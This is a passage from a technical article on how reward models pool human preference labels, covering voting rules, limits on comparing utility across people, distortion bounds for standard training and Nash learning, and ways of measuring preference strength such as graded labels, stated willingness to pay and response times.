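Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people chose one of four options to say how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided the respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's rewards for the four options. Borda ranked the third option first, although no group liked it best, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each option appeared in comparisons also changed the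 Borda winner. The researchers selected this question and derived the rewards from an assumed choice model, so the example shows that the two rankings can differ for realistic opinions, but not how often they do.

Real reward models cannot set each score independently, because the same parameters produce every score. This restriction can break even the link to Borda. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can put two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right one. This happens because other comparisons affect the loss more.

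### Taking a majority vote first

Developers who have several labels for each pair often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's answers as noise. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 0 or 1, apart from ties, and the Borda score becomes the share of rivals that a response beats by majority. Ranking responses by this share is the *Copeland rule*.

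The two rules can give different results. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and no one makes an error.

| Response | Against the other two | Average win rate (Borda) | Majorities won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

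Borda picks B and Copeland picks A, but the rankings don't show whether A or B has the higher average utility. Suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1 and their last choice is worth 0. A then averages 0.6. The smaller group puts B first, so B averages 0.94 if the larger group values it at 0.9, but 0.46 if the larger group values it at 0.1.

Majority voting also discards any information the vote shares could have given about strength of preference, because it turns both a 51% win and a 99% win into a 100% win. Since A now wins every comparison, the gaps between fitted scores again depend on how heavily the developer penalizes large scores.

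### Can we compare one person's utility with another's?

To say that B is better on average, we have to weigh one person's utility difference of 4 against other people's differences of 1. Many economists have denied that comparing utilities between people has any meaning. Doubling the utilities of everyone who prefers A would not change which model they choose, but it would turn B's average lead of 0.25 into an average lead of 0.5 for A.

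Kenneth Arrow rejected comparisons between people in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) and worked from rankings alone. He proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking meets all three of these conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and it has no dictator. Borda fails the second condition, which is why a third response could change the order of the first two above.

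Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility persists even with cardinal utilities if a method may not compare them between people. He also distinguished comparing gains and losses from comparing levels of utility. Adding up gains and losses across people requires a common unit, so that one person's gain of 1 equals another's. Helping whoever is worst off requires comparing levels.

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding people's utilities. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, satisfies the conditions of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem doesn't supply the weights, and choosing them requires comparing utilities between people.

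A developer who pools labels under a common β has already chosen how to weight the annotators. She measures each person's utility in units of the difference at which that person picks the better response 73% of the time, so she treats a more decisive annotator as someone who cares more. She can't infer a common zero point from the labels, because adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change their choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, as a result, only a weighted sum ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits people's choices. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off person, for example, would depend on constants that no comparison can reveal. They recommend equal weights as the natural choice, which is reasonable if β is also equal across people.

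Another common choice is to scale each person's utilities so that her worst response gets 0 and her best gets 1. This can be defended as fair, because everyone has the same range and nobody can gain influence by claiming enormous stakes. But as a measure of how much people care, it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose a medical prompt has two responses, one that warns about a drug interaction and one that omits the warning and reads better. A patient who takes the drug and a reader who only dislikes long answers both get a difference of 1. With only two responses, the average utility of each is just the share of people who prefer it.

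The scale also changes with the set of responses. If someone values two responses at 0 and 1, adding a third that she values at −9 shrinks the rescaled difference between the first two from 1 to 0.1.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

If the best response isn't identified, a developer can still ask how bad a wrong choice could be. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Gölz and colleagues define it, for a method f that learns from n people, as

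$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations},\,\pi_0,\,\tau}\; \limsup_{n\to\infty}\; \frac{\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\tau} U(\pi)}{U_n(f)},$$

where U is average utility and τ limits how far the policy may move from its starting point π₀, which has the same effect as a KL penalty. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method gets only half the average utility it could have had.

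Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, without requiring anyone to use the whole range. This assumption is weaker than scaling each person's utilities separately, and it allows some people to care less than others. It still requires a common unit, and also a common zero because distortion is a ratio. Adding 1 to utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would reduce the ratio between them from 2 to about 1.09.

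If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. Gölz and colleagues suggest imagining a person who picks her worst response over her best 1% of the time. Her β is about 4.6, and the bound is 2.34.

The proof builds a population in which every response wins half of its comparisons against any other. In one example, with β at 4.6, 18.7% of people value response a at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value a at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group prefers a in 99% of comparisons and the second in 38.7%, so a wins 0.187 × 0.99 + 0.813 × 0.387 = 50% overall. The other responses are equally good, so they also tie with each other, and the labels don't show which response is a. If there are many responses, then for any method there is some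 choice of a that it will almost always miss. It then gets an average utility of 0.081, while a would have given 0.187, which is 2.3 times as much. This ratio approaches 2.34 as the majority's preference becomes weaker and the minority smaller.

The bound measures how curved σ is. Near zero, σ has a slope of 1/4, so weak preferences have their full effect. Between 0 and β, its average slope is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, which is 0.107 when β is 4.6. Dividing 0.25 by 0.107 gives 2.34. If σ were a straight line, the two slopes would be equal and the ratio would be 1.

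| | Any method, one label per person | Standard RLHF or DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | At least about β/2 | Between about β and order β² | About β/2 |
| No KL limit, β = 4.6 | At least 2.34 | Between 3.15 and 5.50 | 2.34 |
| With a KL limit | At least about β/2 | Grows exponentially with β | About β/2 |

Without a KL limit, standard training moves all probability to the response with the highest Borda score. With a limit, it can do much worse. Suppose β is 5, and 6.3% of people value response b at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. The starting policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents training from making c common, so the policy can effectively choose only between a, with an average utility of 0.187, and b, with 0.063. In direct comparisons, a beats b 69% of the time. But if c makes up 95% of the responses drawn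 for comparison, the scores of a and b depend mainly on how often they beat c. Response b does so 6.9% of the time and a does so 4.8% of the time, so b gets the higher reward. The policy therefore moves to b, which gives about a third of the average utility of a.

With β at 10, the same construction loses a factor of about 220, but c must then make up about 99.95% of the responses drawn. The exponential result therefore depends on an extreme mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two distributions match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, returns to the exponential result and analyses RLHF with clipped rewards. The paper's subtitle describes RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". The practical lesson for developers is to collect comparisons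 between responses that the policy would produce.

The mismatch also matters when she picks a model from a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and new and highly ranked models appear more often. The site ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard training can have unbounded distortion when the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, and they warn that the leaderboard's rankings may also be sensitive to how pairs are chosen.

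These bounds are mild compared with the classical ones for error-free votes. Suppose 51% of people prefer A by 0.001 and 49% prefer B by 1, with everyone's less preferred response at 0. A wins the vote, but B has about 960 times its average utility, and the ratio grows without limit as the majority's preference weakens. Voting theorists usually avoid this by scaling each person's utilities. Even then, with m responses, any deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order m², and any randomized rule has one of at least order √m. The Borda rule's distortion is infinite. With Bradley–Terry noise, weak preferences produce nearly even votes, so the bounds depend on β and not on the number of responses. They grow without limit as β rises and the noise disappears.

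### Why Nash learning does better

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. A policy wins when people prefer its response to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing. Without a KL limit, the equilibrium matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks the random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. If one response beats every other by majority, the mixture contains only that response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the mixture spreads probability over all three.

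The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any policy inside the KL limit. One of those is π\*, the policy with the highest average utility. The rest of Gölz and colleagues' proof turns "wins at least half" into a statement about utility. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero and ℓ its average slope between 0 and β. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

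$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u - \ell\,v).$$

If u is larger than v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope L. If u is smaller, the curve lies below the straight line to its value at −β, which has slope ℓ. Averaging over people and responses gives

$$0 \;\le\; L\cdot U(\text{NLHF}) - \ell\cdot U(\pi^*),$$

so U(π\*) is at most L/ℓ times U(NLHF), which is exactly the lower bound for any method. The bound for Borda uses the inequality twice, because a Borda winner has only beaten the average sampled response and may never have faced π\*. This squares the ratio and gives 5.50 instead of 2.34. In the example with a, b and c, NLHF compares a with b directly and chooses a.

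The guarantee limits NLHF's worst-case loss, but NLHF still can't recover strength of preference that the labels don't contain. In the example that opened this section, it picks A, as standard training does. Suppose we rescale preferences from 0 to 1, with each person's less preferred response at 0. A's supporters then prefer A by 0.25, B's supporters prefer B by 1, and β becomes 4. Averaged over everyone, A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.25. B's average is therefore 1.33 times A's, which is within the guaranteed limit of 2.07.

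### Asking each person more than once

If each person gives only one label, a population in which everyone is indifferent can't be distinguished from one divided evenly between strong supporters of A and of B, because A is chosen 50% of the time in both. Collecting two independent answers from each person makes it possible to tell them apart, since indifferent people give the same answer twice only half the time, while strong supporters nearly always do.

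In the opening example, 40.1% of people would pick A both times if the population is divided, compared with 30.6% if everyone prefers A by 0.21. In practice, the second question has to be about a similar pair, since people remember their answers. Even two answers from each person about one pair don't determine average utility, because other populations would match both percentages. Determining it requires answers about many pairs and an assumption that connects them.

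In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features. They scale each person's list of weights to length 1, let the developer ask about any combination of feature differences, and, in their main results, assume that people answer without error. Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Each answer shows whether a person favors a given feature difference or its opposite. If the differences point in random directions, the ones a person would favor average out to her weights, reduced by a constant factor. With one answer from each person in a large population, the favored differences average out to the population's mean weights, reduced by the same factor.

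This doesn't contradict the unavoidable loss above, which relied on a majority with only weak preferences. When all lists of weights have the same length, nobody can care little about everything. A person who is nearly indifferent between two responses must care more about some others, and comparing those responses reveals this. But giving all lists the same length also treats everyone as caring equally overall. Someone who cares ten times as much as another person about every feature gets the same weights, so the average is meaningful only to the extent that ignoring this difference is justified.

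Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, even with Bradley–Terry noise. This distribution matters to a developer who cares about inequality. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who maximizes the product of utilities, or subtracts a penalty for spread, prefers the first. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person isn't enough to make such a choice. One graded question per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

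Asking people to pick the best of three responses has a similar effect, because each answer shows that the same person prefers her pick to both of the others. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others that, in a model with hidden utilities, such questions identify essentially the whole distribution of preferences, again under structural conditions.

Extra answers help only if the developer records who gave them and uses a method that considers each person's answers together. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers. Even with two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still applies to any method that gives almost no probability to a response that loses every majority contest. Such methods include Borda and maximal lotteries, and therefore standard training and NLHF.

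Shirali and colleagues study how DPO could use such records. If each label comes with a second one from the same person, they can partly correct the error from treating a mixed population as one person. To find the best policy exactly, they assume that every type of person labels every pair. Their loss then uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no correct loss that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, can use the others. To use those pairs, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each type and average the rewards, which takes more compute and storage and still requires a common unit across types.

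## Collecting strength of preference

To average utilities over people or prompts, a developer needs strengths of preference in a common unit, which comparison labels don't provide. She can ask annotators how much better one response is, or record something that may indicate it, such as how long they take to choose.

### Graded labels

The smallest change is to let annotators say whether the better response is slightly better or much better. NVIDIA did this for a public dataset of 40,476 pairs, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and each has responses from two of 17 language models. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those judging science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those judging code had worked as software engineers.

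For each pair, three to five annotators independently chose the better response, rated it "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and explained why in a sentence or two. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid, in which case NVIDIA removed the pair. NVIDIA coded the other answers from −3 to 3, without 0, and kept the three that were closest to each other. If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the pair. Otherwise, it averaged them and rounded the result.

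Graded labels give more information than comparison labels. If an annotator applies the same standard everywhere, an improvement she calls "much better" is larger than one she calls "slightly better", even when the two improvements are on different prompts. Her labels therefore put improvements in a rough order of size.

Annotators can grade a preference as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", but the steps between these grades have no known size. Coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 treats a "much better" response as three times as large an improvement as a "slightly better" one, and nothing in the annotators' answers supports that ratio. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the thresholds between grades from data. They assume that an annotator perceives the difference in reward with some noise and picks a grade according to which thresholds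 the perceived difference passes. If "better" starts at 1 and "much better" at 3, perceived improvements of 3.5 and 100 get the same grade, because the top grade has no upper limit. The thresholds are also measured in units of the assumed noise, so the estimates fail if some prompts are harder to judge than others.

NVIDIA's guidelines also make the grades largely relative to each prompt. Annotators rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two ratings determines the grade. A difference of at most 1 means "slightly better", 1 to 2 means "better", and 2 or more means "much better". A rating of 5 means the response does exactly what the prompt asked, so a perfect birthday poem and a perfect explanation of a tax form both get 5. Replacing a useless poem with a perfect one therefore gets the same grade as replacing a useless tax explanation with a perfect one,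 regardless of how important each prompt is.

Under the same guidelines, a response is "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or if the two have "major differences in readability and formatting". NVIDIA also told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. A developer therefore can't learn from this dataset how much worse a dangerous medical answer is than a clumsy one.

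Different groups of annotators may also use the grades differently. Labels for general, science and code prompts cluster around "better" in one direction or the other, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around no preference. Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three groups, and another company, Translated, managed those for the multilingual prompts. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. A developer should adjust the multilingual grades toward stronger preferences in the first case but not in the second, and the grades don't show which explanation is right.

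### Scores and sliders

Annotators can also score each response on its own, and the developer can subtract one score from the other. Scoring doesn't require a second response, so it suits a developer who wants to judge a single model's output.

A five-point scale is coarse, though. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which covers an earlier NVIDIA dataset, annotators scored two responses separately and then compared them. When both had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time. The steps may also be unequal. Going from 1 to 2 may turn a useless answer into a barely usable one, while going from 4 to 5 may only remove an awkward phrase, yet subtracting the scores gives 1 in both cases.

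A slider allows finer answers. In 2021 Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues proposed one for robotics in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. A person sees two robot movements and moves the slider toward the one she prefers, further if her preference is stronger. Someone still has to decide what the ends of the slider mean. If an end means "as much better as a response to this prompt could be", the answers again omit importance. If it means the same on every prompt, the annotator has to keep the most serious case in mind while she judges ordinary ones, and many of her answers will be near the middle.

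### Stated willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum wanted a unit that meant the same on every prompt, so they asked labelers about money. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and from conversations that Anthropic released. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience labeling for language models.

1. The labeler reads a prompt and two responses and puts the better response on top.
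2. She enters the most she would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If the price were any higher, she would rather keep the money and take the worse response.
3. Nobody collects the money.
4. Whitfill and Slocum divide each amount by the standard deviation of that labeler's amounts.

For part of the dataset, they used a different unit. They set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it. They included both kinds of answer in the final dataset to make it as large as possible.

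If each dollar is worth the same to a labeler however much she spends, her willingness to pay measures the difference in utility directly. If she would pay $100 to correct a dangerous medical answer and $0.20 to improve the style of another, those two amounts show that she values the correction 500 times as much. Because both amounts are in dollars, they reflect how important each prompt is to her as well as how strongly she prefers one response to the other.

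Whitfill and Slocum show two randomly drawn examples, one from the high amounts and one from the low. The high one, 6.34 after scaling, is for replacing a spreadsheet error message with an answer about data structures. The low one, 0.13, is for a somewhat more informative explanation of the phrase "nuclear family". These amounts make sense, but the examples are easy because one response, the error message, is an obvious failure.

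The labelers reported informally that stating an amount made each pair take roughly 6–10% longer. That is much less extra work than inferring strength from choice frequencies, which took about 240 labels for a single pair in the earlier example with a 95% win rate. However, Whitfill and Slocum didn't time the labelers systematically, and people may answer quickly because they don't think much about the amount.

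People may say they would pay more than they really would, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical answers aren't very different. Uniform exaggeration is also harmless, because tripling every amount leaves the ratios unchanged. But a labeler might triple only the medical amounts, because a high figure sounds responsible, and then the ratio of 500 would become 1,500.

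The instructions also ask what the labeler herself would spend to get the better response. A labeler who doesn't take a drug has little reason to pay for a correct answer about it, though the person who sent the prompt might pay a great deal. A developer could instead ask her what the improvement is worth to that user, or how much of a fixed budget she would spend on it, an idea Whitfill and Slocum mention for future work.

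### What dividing by the standard deviation removes

People also differ in wealth. If one labeler would pay twice as much as another for every improvement because she is richer, her amounts have twice the standard deviation. Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical, which removes the effect of wealth. But it would also make them identical if she were no richer and cared twice as much about every improvement. The amounts alone don't show which is the case, so the division treats everyone as caring equally overall.

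A more serious problem arises if labelers see different kinds of prompts. In CardinalPrefs, only one labeler judged each training pair. Suppose two labelers have the same values, but one sees mostly medical prompts and the other mostly style prompts.

| | Mostly medical prompts | Mostly style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the amounts | $50 | $0.10 |
| Stated value of one improvement | $100 | $0.20 |
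| Value after division | 2 | 2 |

Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation reduces the value of the medical correction from 500 style improvements to one. Assigning prompts to labelers at random would prevent most of this distortion, but one enormous amount can still inflate a labeler's standard deviation and shrink all her other answers.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which model is best. The theorem requires the same constant for every prompt, but dividing by five different standard deviations applies a different constant to each of five sets of prompts. A developer could avoid this by having every labeler value the same few dozen pairs, then using those answers to put the labelers on one scale. This would still treat them as caring equally about the shared pairs, but the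 scale would not depend on which other prompts each labeler saw.

### Lotteries and choices between fixes

Lottery questions measure the spacing between responses to one prompt, but the result also reflects the annotator's attitude to risk. They also take several answers, whereas a stated amount takes only one. Four choices place the probability at which she is indifferent within a range of about six percentage points. Whitfill and Slocum mention lotteries only as future work.

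A developer can also ask the annotator which of two fixes matters more, the question Ana and Ben answered differently. The annotator doesn't have to think about money or chance, but she has to read four responses to give one binary answer. She may also find it hard to compare fixes as different as a corrected dose and a funnier joke.

Putting many improvements in order this way takes many questions. Even 16 improvements have so many possible orders that no procedure can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than 45 binary questions. A developer could reduce the number of questions by first ranking seven reference improvements. An annotator could then place any new improvement among them in three questions, starting with the middle reference. The developer would need to use bundles or probabilities to measure the sizes of only the seven references.

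| Question | What the answer can identify | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this response slightly better, better or much better? | Rough order of improvements | One more judgement | Steps have no known size |
| How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | Rough value of a response on its prompt | A score for each response | Many ties, and steps may be unequal |
| How far would you move the slider? | Strength, if the ends have a fixed meaning | One more judgement | People use the ends differently |
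| What is the most you would pay for the better response? | Strength and importance together | 6–10% more time, as labelers reported | Hypothetical answers, wealth, and whose benefit counts |
| Would you take the middle response or the gamble? | Spacing on one prompt | Several questions per response | Attitudes to risk and misread probabilities |
| Which of these two fixes matters more? | Order of improvements across prompts | Four responses to read | Sizes need many more questions |

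### Why fast choices suggest strong preferences

All these questions require extra work, and people may not know exactly how strongly they prefer something. Some researchers therefore use response time, which an annotation program can record without an extra question. People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference than when two options seem nearly equal. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) cites work by the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), among others, for this pattern.

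The standard explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. A person weighing two responses gathers evidence over time. The evidence drifts toward the better response at a rate v, equal to the difference in utility, but it also fluctuates at random. She chooses when the total reaches a barrier, +a for one response or −a for the other. If v is large, the evidence usually reaches the right barrier quickly. If v is near zero, it wanders for longer and is almost as likely to reach either one. The probability of choosing the better response and the average decision time are

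$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\,\tanh(av)}{v}.$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a choice consistency β of 2a. In the second, tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the preference gets stronger, so the average time for a strong preference is close to a/v. With a barrier of 1, the model gives the following values.

| Difference in utility | Better response chosen | Average decision time |
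|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |
| 10 | Over 99.9999% | 0.10 |

Choice frequencies barely change once the difference reaches 5, but doubling it to 10 still halves the decision time, so response times can measure strong preferences that choice frequencies can't. Sawarni and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The variance of a developer's estimates grows exponentially with the size of the true weights if she uses choices alone, but only linearly if she also uses response times.

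Response times can also separate strength of preference from consistency. In the earlier example, Ben judged prompt 1 carefully and prompt 2 carelessly, so he made each choice as often as Ana did, even though they disagreed about which prompt mattered more. If he was careless in the sense of settling for less evidence, his barrier is lower on prompt 2, and the model predicts different response times for Ben and Ana.

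| | Prompt 1: better response chosen | Prompt 1: average time | Prompt 2: better response chosen | Prompt 2: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Ben | 95% | 1.36 | 73% | 0.03 |

Ana chooses faster on prompt 1, and Ben chooses much faster on prompt 2, which are the prompts where each has the stronger preference. A developer could use the choice frequencies and response times together to recover the correct differences in utility for both of them.

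This works only if the evidence fluctuates equally on every prompt. Suppose Ben's barrier stays the same, but he finds the evidence on prompt 2 harder to read, so it fluctuates more. A developer who assumes equal fluctuation would conclude that his preference is equally strong on both prompts, although the true differences are 1 and 3. Speed, like choice frequency, can reflect how easy two responses are to tell apart rather than how much the difference matters.

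### Response times for language

With text, people also have to read before they decide. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often assume people take a constant time to view images before judging them, but that in language tasks the reading time can depend on the text. Suppose reading takes about a minute, with a standard deviation of ten seconds, and people then take 1 second to decide between one pair of responses and 0.5 seconds to decide between another. A developer would need about 3,200 timings of each pair before the half-second difference was twice its standard error. She could estimate reading time from the length of the responses and subtract it, but people also think about the responses while they read.

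Most tests so far have avoided this difficulty. Sawarni and colleagues used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images. They also describe earlier work by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, in which adding response times made learning substantially more efficient. That method requires an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about, and it assumes a linear reward. Developers usually train nonlinear neural networks as reward models, using pairs they have already collected.

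*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to solve the pooling problem. In the earlier example, 75% of people preferred A by 1 and 25% preferred B by 4, and the win rate was the same as if everyone had preferred A by 0.21. The drift-diffusion model predicts that if everyone has that same preference, people who pick A and people who pick B take equally long on average, about 0.25. In the divided population, it predicts an average of 0.23 for people who pick A and 0.17 for people who pick B, because many of those who pick B strongly prefer it and so decide faster.

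Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate average utility. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on how long the person took, and average the results. They prove that this average has no systematic error for any mix of preferences, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The proof requires everyone to have the same barrier, because a cautious annotator who waits for more evidence would look like someone with weak preferences.

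The barrier's height is usually unknown, so they also estimate it from the response times. Their method relies mainly on the fastest responses, which are also the most likely to be accidental clicks or choices by people who haven't finished reading. They tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. It performed as well as a version that was given the true barrier, while the method that used only choices had a bias that more data didn't remove. But choosing between payments takes little reading, so this is only weak evidence that the method would work for language model responses. Echenique and colleagues add that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times.

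### How ResponseRank uses a rough signal

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank for signals such as response time, which may correctly indicate which of two preferences is stronger but not by how much. The method assumes only that, among similar comparisons, a faster choice indicates a stronger preference, so it doesn't need a formula that links response time to strength.

1. Put comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing. For response times, a group could contain the answers of one annotator, since some people are always faster than others.
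2. Sort the comparisons in each group by the signal, with the fastest choice first.
3. Add an artificial item with a strength of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

In their example, an annotator makes four choices in 1.2, 1.7, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The reward model might then learn differences of 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 between the preferred and rejected responses. Only the order of the times matters, so a long pause during the slowest choice would not affect the result.

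The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. If s₁, …, s_k are the differences in reward for k comparisons, from strongest to weakest, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from the artificial item, since e⁰ = 1. It pushes every difference above zero, so the model scores preferred responses higher. With one comparison in a group, the formula becomes σ(s₁), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. With two comparisons, differences of 1.7 and 0.5 give the observed ranking a probability of 42%, and swapping them lowers that to 17%.

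The choice of groups determines what the model can learn about importance. If a group contains one annotator's judgments on many kinds of prompts, the ranking compares strength of preference across those prompts. A developer might instead group by topic to correct for the longer reading time of medical answers. This removes a source of error, but a medical correction is then never compared with a style improvement, so the ranking gives no evidence about which matters more.

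Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated items with known utilities. They also simulated the response times, making some groups of annotators faster than others. ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset with 61–83% of the data, and it recovered the sizes of utility differences better. Its performance fell when they shuffled the response times, so it was using the information in them, but they had built the link between response time and strength of preference into the simulation.

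They then used MultiPref, a dataset of real judgements about language model responses that does include response times. It contains four annotations for each pair, collected from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. They tried three signals and measured each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

| Signal | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Response time | Poor: not a useful signal |
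| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points higher |

Response time may have failed because annotators also had to rate strength, judge several qualities and explain their choices, which all added to the recorded time. Stated strength has only two levels, "slight" and "clear", so the method could rank two comparisons only if their levels differed.

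Annotator agreement worked best, allowing ResponseRank to match the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations, so a developer who would otherwise collect one per pair saves no annotations. Agreement also measures how many people prefer a response rather than how strongly they prefer it. It may have improved accuracy by showing which labels were reliable, so the gain doesn't establish that the reward model learned the right strengths of preference.

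Kaufmann and colleagues also ran small experiments with simulated robots and a driving task. They used the exact difference in total reward as the strength of each preference, so no person judged it. The reward models generally became more accurate and the trained policies better, but many of the changes were within the margin of error.

### Can people judge magnitudes reliably?

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because they found absolute scores less consistent. That finding applies most directly to scoring one response on its own. Annotators who give graded labels or state their willingness to pay are still judging the difference between two responses side by side, so the finding is weaker evidence for the common objection that people's answers about strength are too inconsistent to be useful.

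NVIDIA's earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, allows a partial test because annotators both scored and compared the same responses. The researchers measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw graded preferences, which they call moderate. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar preference ratings for each pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs that averaged to no preference, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores.

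Filtering produces much of the final figure, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of good reliability. If three annotators chose among the six grades at random, the same filters would leave only the pairs on which all three happened to favour the same response, and kappa for those pairs would be at least 0.77. NVIDIA's annotators did much better than chance, because the filters discarded only about 30% of their pairs and would discard 75% of the random annotators' pairs. But the raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how well individual grades agree. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference comes from similarly filtered answers.

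The grades also correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because annotators scored both responses just before comparing them and had reason to be consistent.

Agreement between annotators is an imperfect measure of their reliability. Two annotators can grade the same pair differently because one was careless or because their preferences differ in strength. To find out how reliable an annotator is, a developer has to ask her about the same pair again after she has forgotten her first answer.

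Predicting the grades is also hard. On 448 held-out pairs, Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model predicted the exact grade on a seven-level scale 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Some of the errors come from the reward model rather than the annotators, so these figures don't measure human reliability directly.

Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with pairs of models is a better test of whether stated amounts are useful. The labelers also stated an amount for each of the three prompts. The algorithm that used these amounts favoured a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90% of the 401 cases, and the algorithm that used only order did so in 83%. The algorithms disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the labeler preferred the amount-based choice in 32 of these, preferred the order-based choice in 4, and was indifferent in 12.

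The amounts therefore contained information about trade-offs that the order didn't, even if they were noisy. The result may somewhat overstate how useful the amounts are, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising. The same labelers also gave both kinds of answer, so the experiment tests whether their amounts predict their own choices, not whether they would predict the developer's.

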